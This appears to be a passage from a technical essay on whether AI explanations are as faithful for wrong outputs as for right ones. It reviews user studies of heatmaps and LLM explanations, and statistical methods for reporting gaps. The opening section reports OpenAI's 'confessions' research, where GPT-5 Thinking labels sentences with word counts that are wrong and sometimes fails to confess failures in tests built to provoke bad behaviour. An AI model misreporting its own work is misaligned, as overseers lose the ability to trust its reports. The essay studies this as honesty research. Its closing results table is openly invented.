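OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to report its own failures. The model could follow its answer with a "confession" that lists what the answer was supposed to do and whether it did so. In training, the reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, and admitting a failure never lowered the reward for the answer.

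In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labelled each sentence with the required word count, whether or not the count was right. In its confession, it admitted that the counts were wrong.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model failed to comply and also failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all answers, not of failures:

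missed admissions among failures = share of answers that fail without a confession ÷ share of answers that fail

The 4.4% would mean that the model missed 8.8% of its failures if it failed half the time, and 44% if it failed a tenth of the time. The share of failures missed is what matters for judging whether a confession can be trusted when an answer is wrong.

In a confession, the model reports what it did wrong but not necessarily why, so even an accurate confession may not be a faithful explanation of the error. According to OpenAI, almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. Confessions should therefore work best when the model took a shortcut or disobeyed an instruction and can recognize this afterwards. They are likely to help much less with ordinary factual mistakes, where the model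 would give the same wrong answer if asked again.

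## Whether explanations help people foresee a model's mistakes

Someone who understands why a model makes mistakes should be able to predict some of them. Simulatability tests check this by asking people what a model will output, with and without an explanation. (Language models can take the test instead of people, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can bypass the explanation.)

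Predicting a model's output is different from judging whether it is right. Anyone who knows dogs can see that "wolf" is the wrong label for a husky, but they can't tell from this that the classifier will mislabel the next husky in snow. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) scored both tasks in a pilot study with 33 people. With explanations that divided the evidence among the parts of a bird, participants picked the true species in 43.4% of trials and predicted the classifier's choice in 51.5%. The study doesn't report separate prediction scores for right and wrong outputs.

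### What the reader brings

A faithful explanation can fail this test because of the reader. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people start by expecting a model to see what they see. When they get a heatmap, they compare it with the one they would have drawn themselves for each possible label. The better the match, the more likely they think that label is:

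new probability of a label ∝ old probability × *e*^(*λ* × similarity)

Here *λ* sets how strongly the similarity counts. Suppose a reader looks at the husky and gives "husky" a probability of 0.8 and "wolf" 0.2, then sees a heatmap that highlights the snow. If the reader associates wolves with snow, the similarity might be 0.3 for "wolf" and 0.1 for "husky". With *λ* = 5, the odds of "wolf" against "husky" rise by a factor of *e*^(5 × 0.2) ≈ 2.7, and the probability of "wolf" rises to about 0.40. A reader who wouldn't have highlighted snow for either animal keeps "wolf" at 0.2, although the heatmap is just as faithful.

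Across 89 pictures, the theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's answers. The theory also fitted the answers better than a version that left out the heatmaps.

### Heatmaps for misclassified pictures

The image classifiers in these studies are long out of date, so the findings about the models are only of historical interest. But people probably still read heatmaps in much the same way.

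Yang and colleagues used ResNet-50, which got 59 of the 89 pictures wrong. For each picture, participants predicted whether the classifier had chosen the true label or one alternative. When the classifier was wrong, the alternative was the label it had given. Forty-one people saw only the pictures, and 46 others also saw a heatmap computed much like those of RISE. The table shows how often people's predictions matched the classifier's output, as calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

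| Classifier's output | Without heatmap | With heatmap | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 33% | 47% | +14 |
| Right | 86% | 83% | −3 |

The heatmaps helped people predict the classifier's errors, but people who saw them still did slightly worse than a coin toss on those cases. With heatmaps, people chose the true label much less often when the classifier was wrong (53% instead of 67%), but almost as often when it was right. The heatmaps therefore helped people tell the two cases apart, rather than just making them more suspicious of every picture.

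This doesn't show that the heatmaps were more faithful when the classifier was wrong. People already predicted the classifier well when it was right, so heatmaps could do little to improve their predictions in those cases.

The average effect depends on the share of errors in the test. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of these pictures, and the average gain was 8 points. If the classifier were right 95% of the time, and the heatmaps had the same effect on people's performance for the pictures it gets wrong and for those it gets right, the average would be a loss of about 2 points.

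*How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020) found that heatmaps made people worse at predicting errors. Shen and Huang told online workers that a classifier had mislabelled a picture, gave them the true label, and asked which of five labels the classifier had chosen. The other four options were random picks from ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Some workers also saw five heatmaps from three attribution methods.

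In the first experiment, Shen and Huang divided 200 pictures equally between the two conditions and assigned nine workers to each picture. Accuracy was 81% without heatmaps and 73% with them. Many workers took part in both conditions, so Shen and Huang ran a stricter experiment with 200 new pictures. Five workers saw each picture with heatmaps and five others saw it without, and nobody took part in both conditions. Accuracy was again lower with heatmaps, at 63% compared with 73% without. The table breaks down the second experiment's results by what Shen and Huang judged to be the likely cause of each error.

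| Likely cause | Pictures | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-looking object | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| Only part of the object used | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| Another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| Background or setting | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| Gold label probably wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |

Only the drops for backgrounds and for similar-looking objects were statistically significant. The drop for backgrounds is surprising, because these errors resemble the husky-in-snow example, where a heatmap should help most. It comes from only 18 pictures, but the first experiment found a similar drop.

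Shen and Huang suggest that attribution methods may work poorly when the classifier has failed. Their experiments can't test this, because they contain no correct outputs for comparison.

### Why the results differ

The difference in tasks is probably the main reason for the different results. Yang and colleagues' participants didn't know whether the classifier was right, and they had only two labels to choose from. When the classifier was wrong, a heatmap could help just by making them doubt the true label, because rejecting it left only the classifier's answer. Shen and Huang's workers already knew that the classifier was wrong and had to work out what it had seen instead. A heatmap is much less useful for this, since it shows where the evidence was but not what the classifier took it for. If a classifier confuses two kinds of fox, a perfectly faithful heatmap may highlight the face whichever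 kind the classifier names.

Shen and Huang's workers also had less to gain from heatmaps. The four random labels were usually easy to rule out, so even without heatmaps the workers did far better than the 20% expected from guessing. Seeing five heatmaps at once may have distracted them from the obvious choice. The studies used different attribution methods, and neither measured how faithful its heatmaps were. Running both tasks with the same pictures and heatmaps would show how much the task matters.

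In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), 64 people with a technical background predicted whether a classifier would detect a cat or a horse in 14 pictures. For each picture, they saw 12 similar ones with the classifier's results. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for the similar pictures, but never for the one whose result they had to predict.

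Overall accuracy was 60.7% with heatmaps and 55.1% without. On errors, people who saw heatmaps were right only 43.8% of the time when the classifier missed an animal and 49.2% of the time when it detected one that wasn't there. Alqaraawi and colleagues also report accuracy on each kind of picture for all participants together. As half of them saw heatmaps, we can estimate the accuracy of the other half:

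| Classifier's output | Pictures | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 6 | 79% | 80% |
| Missed animal | 4 | 30% | 44% |
| False detection | 4 | 45% | 49% |

As in Yang and colleagues' study, nearly all of the benefit came from errors, but there were only eight. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about the separate outcomes, partly because they did not fully balance the order of the pictures and included no pictures where the classifier correctly detected nothing.

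*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies, found a similar pattern. Heatmaps mostly helped people predict or assess the AI when it was wrong, and mostly helped them classify the picture themselves when the AI was right. Exceptions included studies where the AI confused similar classes and its heatmaps looked almost the same for right and wrong outputs. The results were very mixed overall. Of the 47 studies that compared heatmaps with no explanation, 55% had at least one comparison that showed a benefit, 30% had at least one that showed harm and 70% had at least one that showed no effect.

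### Written explanations and false trust

Written explanations can raise people's confidence far more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4% and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. The study doesn't report the human results separately for GPT-4's right and wrong answers.

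Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did make this split, but they asked people whether an answer was right, not what the model would answer. They gave high-school graduates difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, which most participants could follow but not solve. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers, and the others also saw one of the following:

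- DeepSeek-R1's full chain of thought
- a summary of that chain of thought
- a one-sided explanation, written by another model with instructions to explain why the answer was correct
- a two-sided explanation, with reasons why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
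| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

A larger difference means people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the chain of thought accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and they distinguished the two as well as people who saw two-sided explanations. These results don't support the paper's conclusions that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that chains of thought made people accept answers whether or not they were correct.

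Only one-sided explanations increased the acceptance of wrong answers, by 3.8 points. Acceptance fell by 7 points with two-sided explanations. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so both differences could easily be due to chance, as could any difference of less than about 14 points.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. One-sided explanations reduced false trust from 47.3% to 43.9%, even though people accepted a few more wrong answers, because they also accepted many more right ones. The measure also depends on the model's accuracy. If the model were right 95% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, false trust with one-sided explanations would be 4%, but people would still accept 58% of the wrong answers.

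Participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, which were written without seeing DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but for only 56.5% of the actual chains of thought. So people's feeling that they understand the model is a poor guide to whether an explanation is faithful.

Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the chain of thought helpful, compared with 35.6% when they didn't. They were also less accurate when they found it helpful, judging 55.8% of the answers correctly rather than 66.7%. However, they rated the explanation after judging the answer, so accepting an answer may have made its explanation seem more helpful. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly found that people's trust in flawed reasoning depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer,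 and that people who agreed more noticed fewer errors.

### Why a good average can hide the harm

A convincing but unfaithful explanation can stop someone from checking a wrong answer, as when the husky's long muzzle and grey coat are given as the reasons for labelling it "wolf". An unfaithful explanation often does little damage when the answer is right, because the person who believes it still acts on a right answer.

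Explanations of the wrong answers people accept have little effect on an average faithfulness score. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and people accept 58% of the wrong ones, so they act on 29 mistakes. If the explanations of all 29 scored 0 instead of a perfect 1, the average would fall by only 0.029.

Persuasive explanations also have benefits, which can outweigh the harm when mistakes have minor consequences. At the acceptance rates in Palod and colleagues' study, adding one-sided explanations to those 1,000 answers would lead people to accept about 129 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones. The harm would outweigh the benefit only if accepting a wrong answer did about 70 times as much harm as accepting a right one did good, as it might with a drug dose.

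## How to report explanation quality separately for right and wrong outputs

An average can also hide poor explanations for particular groups of people. Fairness researchers have measured this since 2022, and much of their approach can also be used to compare explanations of right and wrong outputs.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, trained models to predict outcomes such as whether a law student would pass the bar exam. They then imitated each model with simpler models that people can read, and measured how often the imitation gave the same answer as the original. They call this fidelity, and they compared it between sexes or racial groups using two measures:

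maximum gap from average = overall fidelity − fidelity for the worst-off group

mean gap between groups = average size of the difference over all pairs of groups

The maximum gap was 21.4 percentage points, for LIME explanations of a neural network that predicted bar exam results, although overall fidelity was above 85% for every model.

Neither the mean gap nor the maximum gap suits right and wrong outputs without changes. With only two groups, the mean gap is the absolute value of the correctness gap, so it doesn't show which group has the better explanations. The maximum gap depends on the size of the groups. For a model that is 95% accurate, it is 0.38 if explanations score 0.40 lower on errors, but only 0.02 if they score 0.40 lower on correct outputs, because correct outputs make up most of the overall average. Reporting each group's mean score and the signed correctness gap is clearer.

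Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, also tested whether such differences were statistically significant. They were in 18.5% of 162 combinations of dataset, model, explanation method and measure. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, survey the later work and propose a six-step audit. A similar procedure for right and wrong outputs could have these steps:

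| Step | Current use |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the model's own output as the reference | common for attribution |
| 2. Label outputs as correct, wrong, hallucinated, abstained or disputed | most studies use only "correct" and "wrong"; the rest is a proposal |
| 3. Score explanations with at least two measures, next to random explanations | both in use, but rarely split by correctness |
| 4. Report both means, the gap with an interval, and the share of outputs without an explanation | some studies report both means; the full set is a proposal |
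| 5. Adjust for difficulty, confidence and length | in use for other features of reasoning; a proposal for faithfulness |
| 6. Compare right and wrong answers to the same prompt | in use for other features of reasoning; a proposal for faithfulness |

### Fixing and labelling the output

The analyst saves the model's output before explaining it, then measures how strongly each altered input still supports that output. Shanklin and colleagues hold the predicted class fixed, and Yuan and colleagues hold the whole response fixed. This avoids the problem in the record-matching study, where scoring against the gold label could give a good explanation of an error a bad score. The analyst needs the gold label only to sort the outputs as right or wrong, and ideally someone who hasn't seen the explanations does the sorting.

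Hallucinations need their own label because their cause often lies outside the input, so deletion tests, which remove parts of the input, can't detect it. Abstentions, where the model declines to answer, are neither right nor wrong. If they were counted as errors, refusals could make up most of a cautious model's errors.

An output is disputed if its gold label is doubtful. If explanations average 0.80 on correct outputs and 0.60 on errors, but 10 of 50 apparent errors are really correct, the mean for the apparent errors is 0.64 and the measured gap falls from 0.20 to 0.16. The analyst can leave disputed outputs out of the main result, then recalculate the gap twice, once counting them all as correct and once counting them all as wrong.

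*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) is a precedent for reporting results for right and wrong answers side by side, though it measured how useful the reasoning was, not how faithful. The study gave models' reasoning to weaker models and measured how often they then reached the right answer. Their success rate was 33.0 percentage points lower on average with reasoning that had led to a wrong answer. Some answers only look wrong because the grading program can't read their format. The study considered this possibility, but the drop is too large for formatting errors to explain easily.

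### Why one measure is not enough

Shanklin and colleagues sort eight measures of faithfulness into three families:

- **Correspondence:** attribution scores should predict how much the output changes when parts of the input change.
- **Dependence:** changing the parts that the explanation picks out should change the output. Comprehensiveness belongs here.
- **Retained support:** those parts should be enough to sustain the output, or changing the others should leave it alone. Sufficiency and insertion belong here.

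They use a model with four input features to show how the families of measures can conflict. The model gives a score of 20 when all four features are present, and removing one lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The score is only 1 when just features 1 and 2 are present, but 6 when just features 3 and 4 are. The table compares three attributions of the same output. Infidelity, a correspondence measure, is the average squared difference between each feature's attribution and the drop in score when that feature is removed.

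| Attribution to features 1–4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each measure gives the highest score to a different attribution. The attribution in the top row gives the exact effect of removing each feature, but its top two features are nearly useless without the others.

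A gap in explanation quality between right and wrong outputs can appear on one measure and vanish or reverse on another, as happened with deletion and insertion on visual questions. Differences between groups of people can also depend on the measure. Dai and colleagues found at least one significant difference in 20 combinations of dataset, model and explanation method, and in half of these combinations the difference appeared on only one measure. A report should include at least one measure of dependence and one of retained support, and the analyst should choose them before seeing the results.

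The purpose of the explanation can help with the choice. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo would split the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. If the record of credit use is wrong, correcting it would lower the score by 4, but the applicant would have no reason to check it. For finding errors in the input, the effect of changing one factor at a time therefore matters more than dividing the score fairly among the factors. But changing one factor at a time has no effect when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, so this test would miss both.

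For each output, the analyst should also score several random explanations of the same size and report how much better the real explanation scores. DeYoung and colleagues used random word rankings for this comparison, and Yamauchi and colleagues used random phrases. If there is enough compute, scaling each score between the worst and best attainable scores also corrects for evidence scattered across the input.

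The gap can also depend on how many features the explanation uses. Balagopalan and colleagues found larger gaps between groups on hospital data when LIME and SHAP explanations used fewer features. SHAP had no gap when it used all the features, because its scores then add up to the model's output by construction. A gap of zero is uninformative in such a case, as it was for CERTA's validity.

### The gap and its interval

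Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for comparing the scores of two models. The formula for independent groups also works for the correctness gap:

standard error = √(*s*₁² ÷ *n*₁ + *s*₂² ÷ *n*₂)

95% interval = gap ± 1.96 × standard error

Here *s*₁ is the standard deviation of the scores on correct outputs and *n*₁ is the number of correct outputs, and *s*₂ and *n*₂ are the corresponding values for errors.

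The formula assumes the items are independent, which they aren't if several questions concern the same passage. When Miller allowed for this on DROP, a reading test, the standard error for Anthropic's models rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Reducing a standard error by that factor takes about nine times as many passages. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), another study found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

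One remedy is to resample whole groups of related items. The analyst draws passages at random, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the original test, keeping all outputs for each passage together. The analyst then recalculates the gap, repeats the draw and calculation a few thousand times, and uses the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that computes intervals of this kind.

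If the test combines several datasets, the analyst should calculate the gap within each one and then average the gaps, as *AbductionBench* (2026) does for features of reasoning. This prevents the mixing problem seen in the record-matching study. Weighting each dataset by its number of errors keeps a dataset with two errors from having as much influence as one with 200.

The report should also state what share of errors have no explanation, because the errors that a method can explain may be unusually easy ones, as in Tan and colleagues' study of wrong tokens. Suppose a method explains 60% of errors, with a mean score of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean for all errors would be 0.42 if the missing explanations had all scored 0, and 0.82 if they had all scored 1. Reporting the same share for correct outputs shows whether the method fails to produce explanations more often for errors.

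### How many errors a study needs

For a model that is 95% accurate, with 1,000 items and a standard deviation of 0.25 in both groups:

standard error = 0.25 × √(1 ÷ 950 + 1 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.036

The gap is then known to within about ±0.07. Narrowing this to ±0.03 takes about 280 errors, or 5,600 items. More accurate models need even larger tests:

| Accuracy | Errors in 1,000 items | Interval from 1,000 items | Items needed for ±0.03 |
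|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | ±0.04 | 1,700 |
| 95% | 50 | ±0.07 | 5,600 |
| 99% | 10 | ±0.16 | 27,000 |

Even with an interval of ±0.03, a study would detect a true gap of 0.03 only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 570 errors, or 11,500 items for a model with 95% accuracy. Miller calculates that about 1,000 questions are enough to detect a difference of 0.03 between two models 80% of the time. That comparison needs fewer questions because both models answer all of them, so it doesn't depend on a small group of errors.

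A small study that finds no gap provides little evidence that explanations are equally good for right and wrong outputs. With 50 errors, a measured gap of zero is compatible with a true gap of 0.06 in either direction. To claim there is no meaningful gap, the analyst should decide in advance the largest gap that would not matter, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit.

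### Explaining more of the errors

Post-hoc explanations take a lot of compute, but the analyst can avoid most of it by running the model on all 5,600 items and explaining only the 280 errors and a random 1,000 of the 5,320 correct outputs. This requires less than a quarter of the explanations and widens the interval only from ±0.030 to ±0.033.

The group means and the gap between them need no correction, because the 1,000 correct outputs are a random sample, but the overall average does need one. If the explanations score 0.80 on correct outputs and 0.60 on errors, the plain average of the 1,280 scores is 0.76. Weighting the two means by the actual shares of correct and wrong outputs, 95% and 5%, gives the correct average of 0.79.

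If an analyst oversamples hard prompts to get more errors, the outputs within each group, right and wrong, also need weights. Suppose the analyst runs all 2,000 hard prompts in a collection but only a quarter of the 8,000 easy ones, and finds 400 errors on the hard prompts and 25 on the easy ones. Each output from an easy prompt, right or wrong, represents four in the full collection, so it must count four times. If explanations score 0.55 on hard errors and 0.75 on easy ones, the mean score for errors is 0.56 without weights and 0.59 with them.

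Popoola and Sheppard describe another way to deal with small groups, called shrinkage, which pulls an uncertain estimate towards the average. Using it for the correctness gap would be a mistake, because moving the mean for errors halfway to the overall average would almost halve the gap, and the effect would be strongest in the smallest studies. Shrinkage makes more sense among kinds of error, for example to pull the mean for a few hallucinations towards the mean for all errors.

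### Adjusting for difficulty, confidence and length

Like difficulty and low confidence, long reasoning tends to go with errors, as *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports for three sets of mathematics problems. Any of these could lower an explanation's score. A regression estimates how much of the gap remains when they are equal:

score = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × wrong + *b*₂ × difficulty + *b*₃ × confidence + *b*₄ × log(length) + dataset term

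"Wrong" is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct output, so the adjusted correctness gap is −*b*₁. Difficulty could be the share of other models that get the question wrong. Confidence could be the probability the model assigns to its output.

Suppose the raw gap is 0.12, the average difficulty is 0.6 for errors and 0.2 for correct outputs, and *b*₂ is −0.20. Difficulty then accounts for 0.20 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.08 of the gap. If confidence and length make no difference, the adjusted gap is 0.04.

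*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) uses a similar regression to compare the wording of right and wrong reasoning, with terms for length, model and question. On one set of puzzles, reasoning that led to a wrong answer contained 0.44 more hedging expressions per 1,000 characters (95% interval 0.18 to 0.69). On another set, the interval included zero. Researchers could apply the same method to faithfulness scores.

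A report should give both the raw and adjusted gaps because they serve different purposes. The raw gap matters to someone who relies on a model's explanations, since that person encounters all of its errors, including those on hard inputs and those where the model is uncertain. The adjusted gap is for researchers who want to know whether being wrong in itself affects explanation quality. It is less reliable if the model is rarely wrong when confident, because the regression then has to extrapolate to explanations of confident errors. An imperfect measure of difficulty will also leave some of difficulty's effect in *b*₁.

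### Right and wrong answers to the same prompt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Comparing those answers removes differences in difficulty between questions without having to measure them:

1. Run each prompt at least ten times with the model's normal settings.
2. Keep the prompts that produce both right and wrong answers.
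3. Score an explanation of each answer. For each prompt, subtract the mean score of the wrong answers from that of the right ones.
4. Average these differences over the prompts, and calculate the interval from how much they vary between prompts.

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compares chains of thought this way and finds that shorter ones are generally more accurate, even among answers to the same question. Nobody seems to have used this design to compare faithfulness.

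The chance of getting both right and wrong answers to a prompt depends on how often the model gets it right. Ten runs produce both for almost every prompt with 50% accuracy, but for only 40% of prompts with 95% accuracy and 10% of those with 99%. Raising the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, would produce more errors, but Miller advises against changing it unless the aim is to study the model at the new setting. The extra errors might also be ones the model rarely makes in normal use.

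Pairing can make the estimate much more precise. Suppose the standard deviation of 0.25 consists of 0.20 between prompts and 0.15 between answers to the same prompt (0.20² + 0.15² = 0.25²). With five right and five wrong answers, the chance error in one prompt's difference is:

0.15 × √(1 ÷ 5 + 1 ÷ 5) ≈ 0.095

If the true gap also varies between prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.10, 100 prompts give an interval of ±0.027. This requires 1,000 explanations, though finding 100 suitable prompts may take many more runs of the model.

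### What pairing cannot fix

The paired design leaves out errors that the model makes every time, including the systematic errors that may be easiest to explain. A model that has learned a false fact, for example, will usually repeat it. Most image classifiers always give the same output for the same picture, so the design doesn't work for them. The best substitute is to compare different pictures of similar difficulty.

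Right and wrong answers to the same prompt can still differ in confidence and length. The analyst can adjust for this by adding a separate term for each prompt to the regression. This is especially important for confidence, because Liu and colleagues found that it was linked to faithfulness much more consistently than correctness was.

Repeated wrong answers may also be the same mistake. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on. Five wrong answers to one prompt may therefore provide little more information than one, and many runs can't make up for having few prompts.

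Some prompts produce mixed answers because the question is ambiguous or the gold label is wrong. Selecting prompts with mixed answers makes such cases more common in the sample, so someone should check the selected prompts by hand.

### A sample report

All numbers in this example are invented. A language model receives 6,000 questions. It declines to answer 180, and another 60 have doubtful gold labels. The analyst tries to explain all 300 errors and a random 1,000 of the 5,460 correct answers.

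| Invented results | Correct | Wrong | Hallucinated | All errors | Correctness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,460 | 180 | 120 | 300 | – |
| Answers selected for explanation | 1,000 | 180 | 120 | 300 | – |
| No explanation produced | 1% | 5% | 30% | 15% | – |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.11 ± 0.03 |
| Comprehensiveness, lead over random (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.32 | +0.08 ± 0.03 |
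| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.21 | −0.01 ± 0.03 |
| Sufficiency, lead over random (higher is better) | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.19 | +0.06 ± 0.03 |
| Comprehensiveness, adjusted for difficulty, confidence and length | – | – | – | – | +0.04 ± 0.04 |
| Comprehensiveness, 100 paired prompts | – | – | – | – | +0.02 ± 0.03 |

Overall comprehensiveness, weighted by the number of answers, is 0.51, almost the same as for correct answers alone. The separate columns show that explanations are worse on errors, especially hallucinations, almost a third of which have no explanation. Raw sufficiency hardly differs between right and wrong answers, but on both measures explanations beat random ones by less when the answer is wrong. The adjusted and paired results suggest that much of the gap comes from difficulty, confidence or length. They don't rule out a small effect of being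 wrong, and the paired result doesn't cover errors that the model makes every time.
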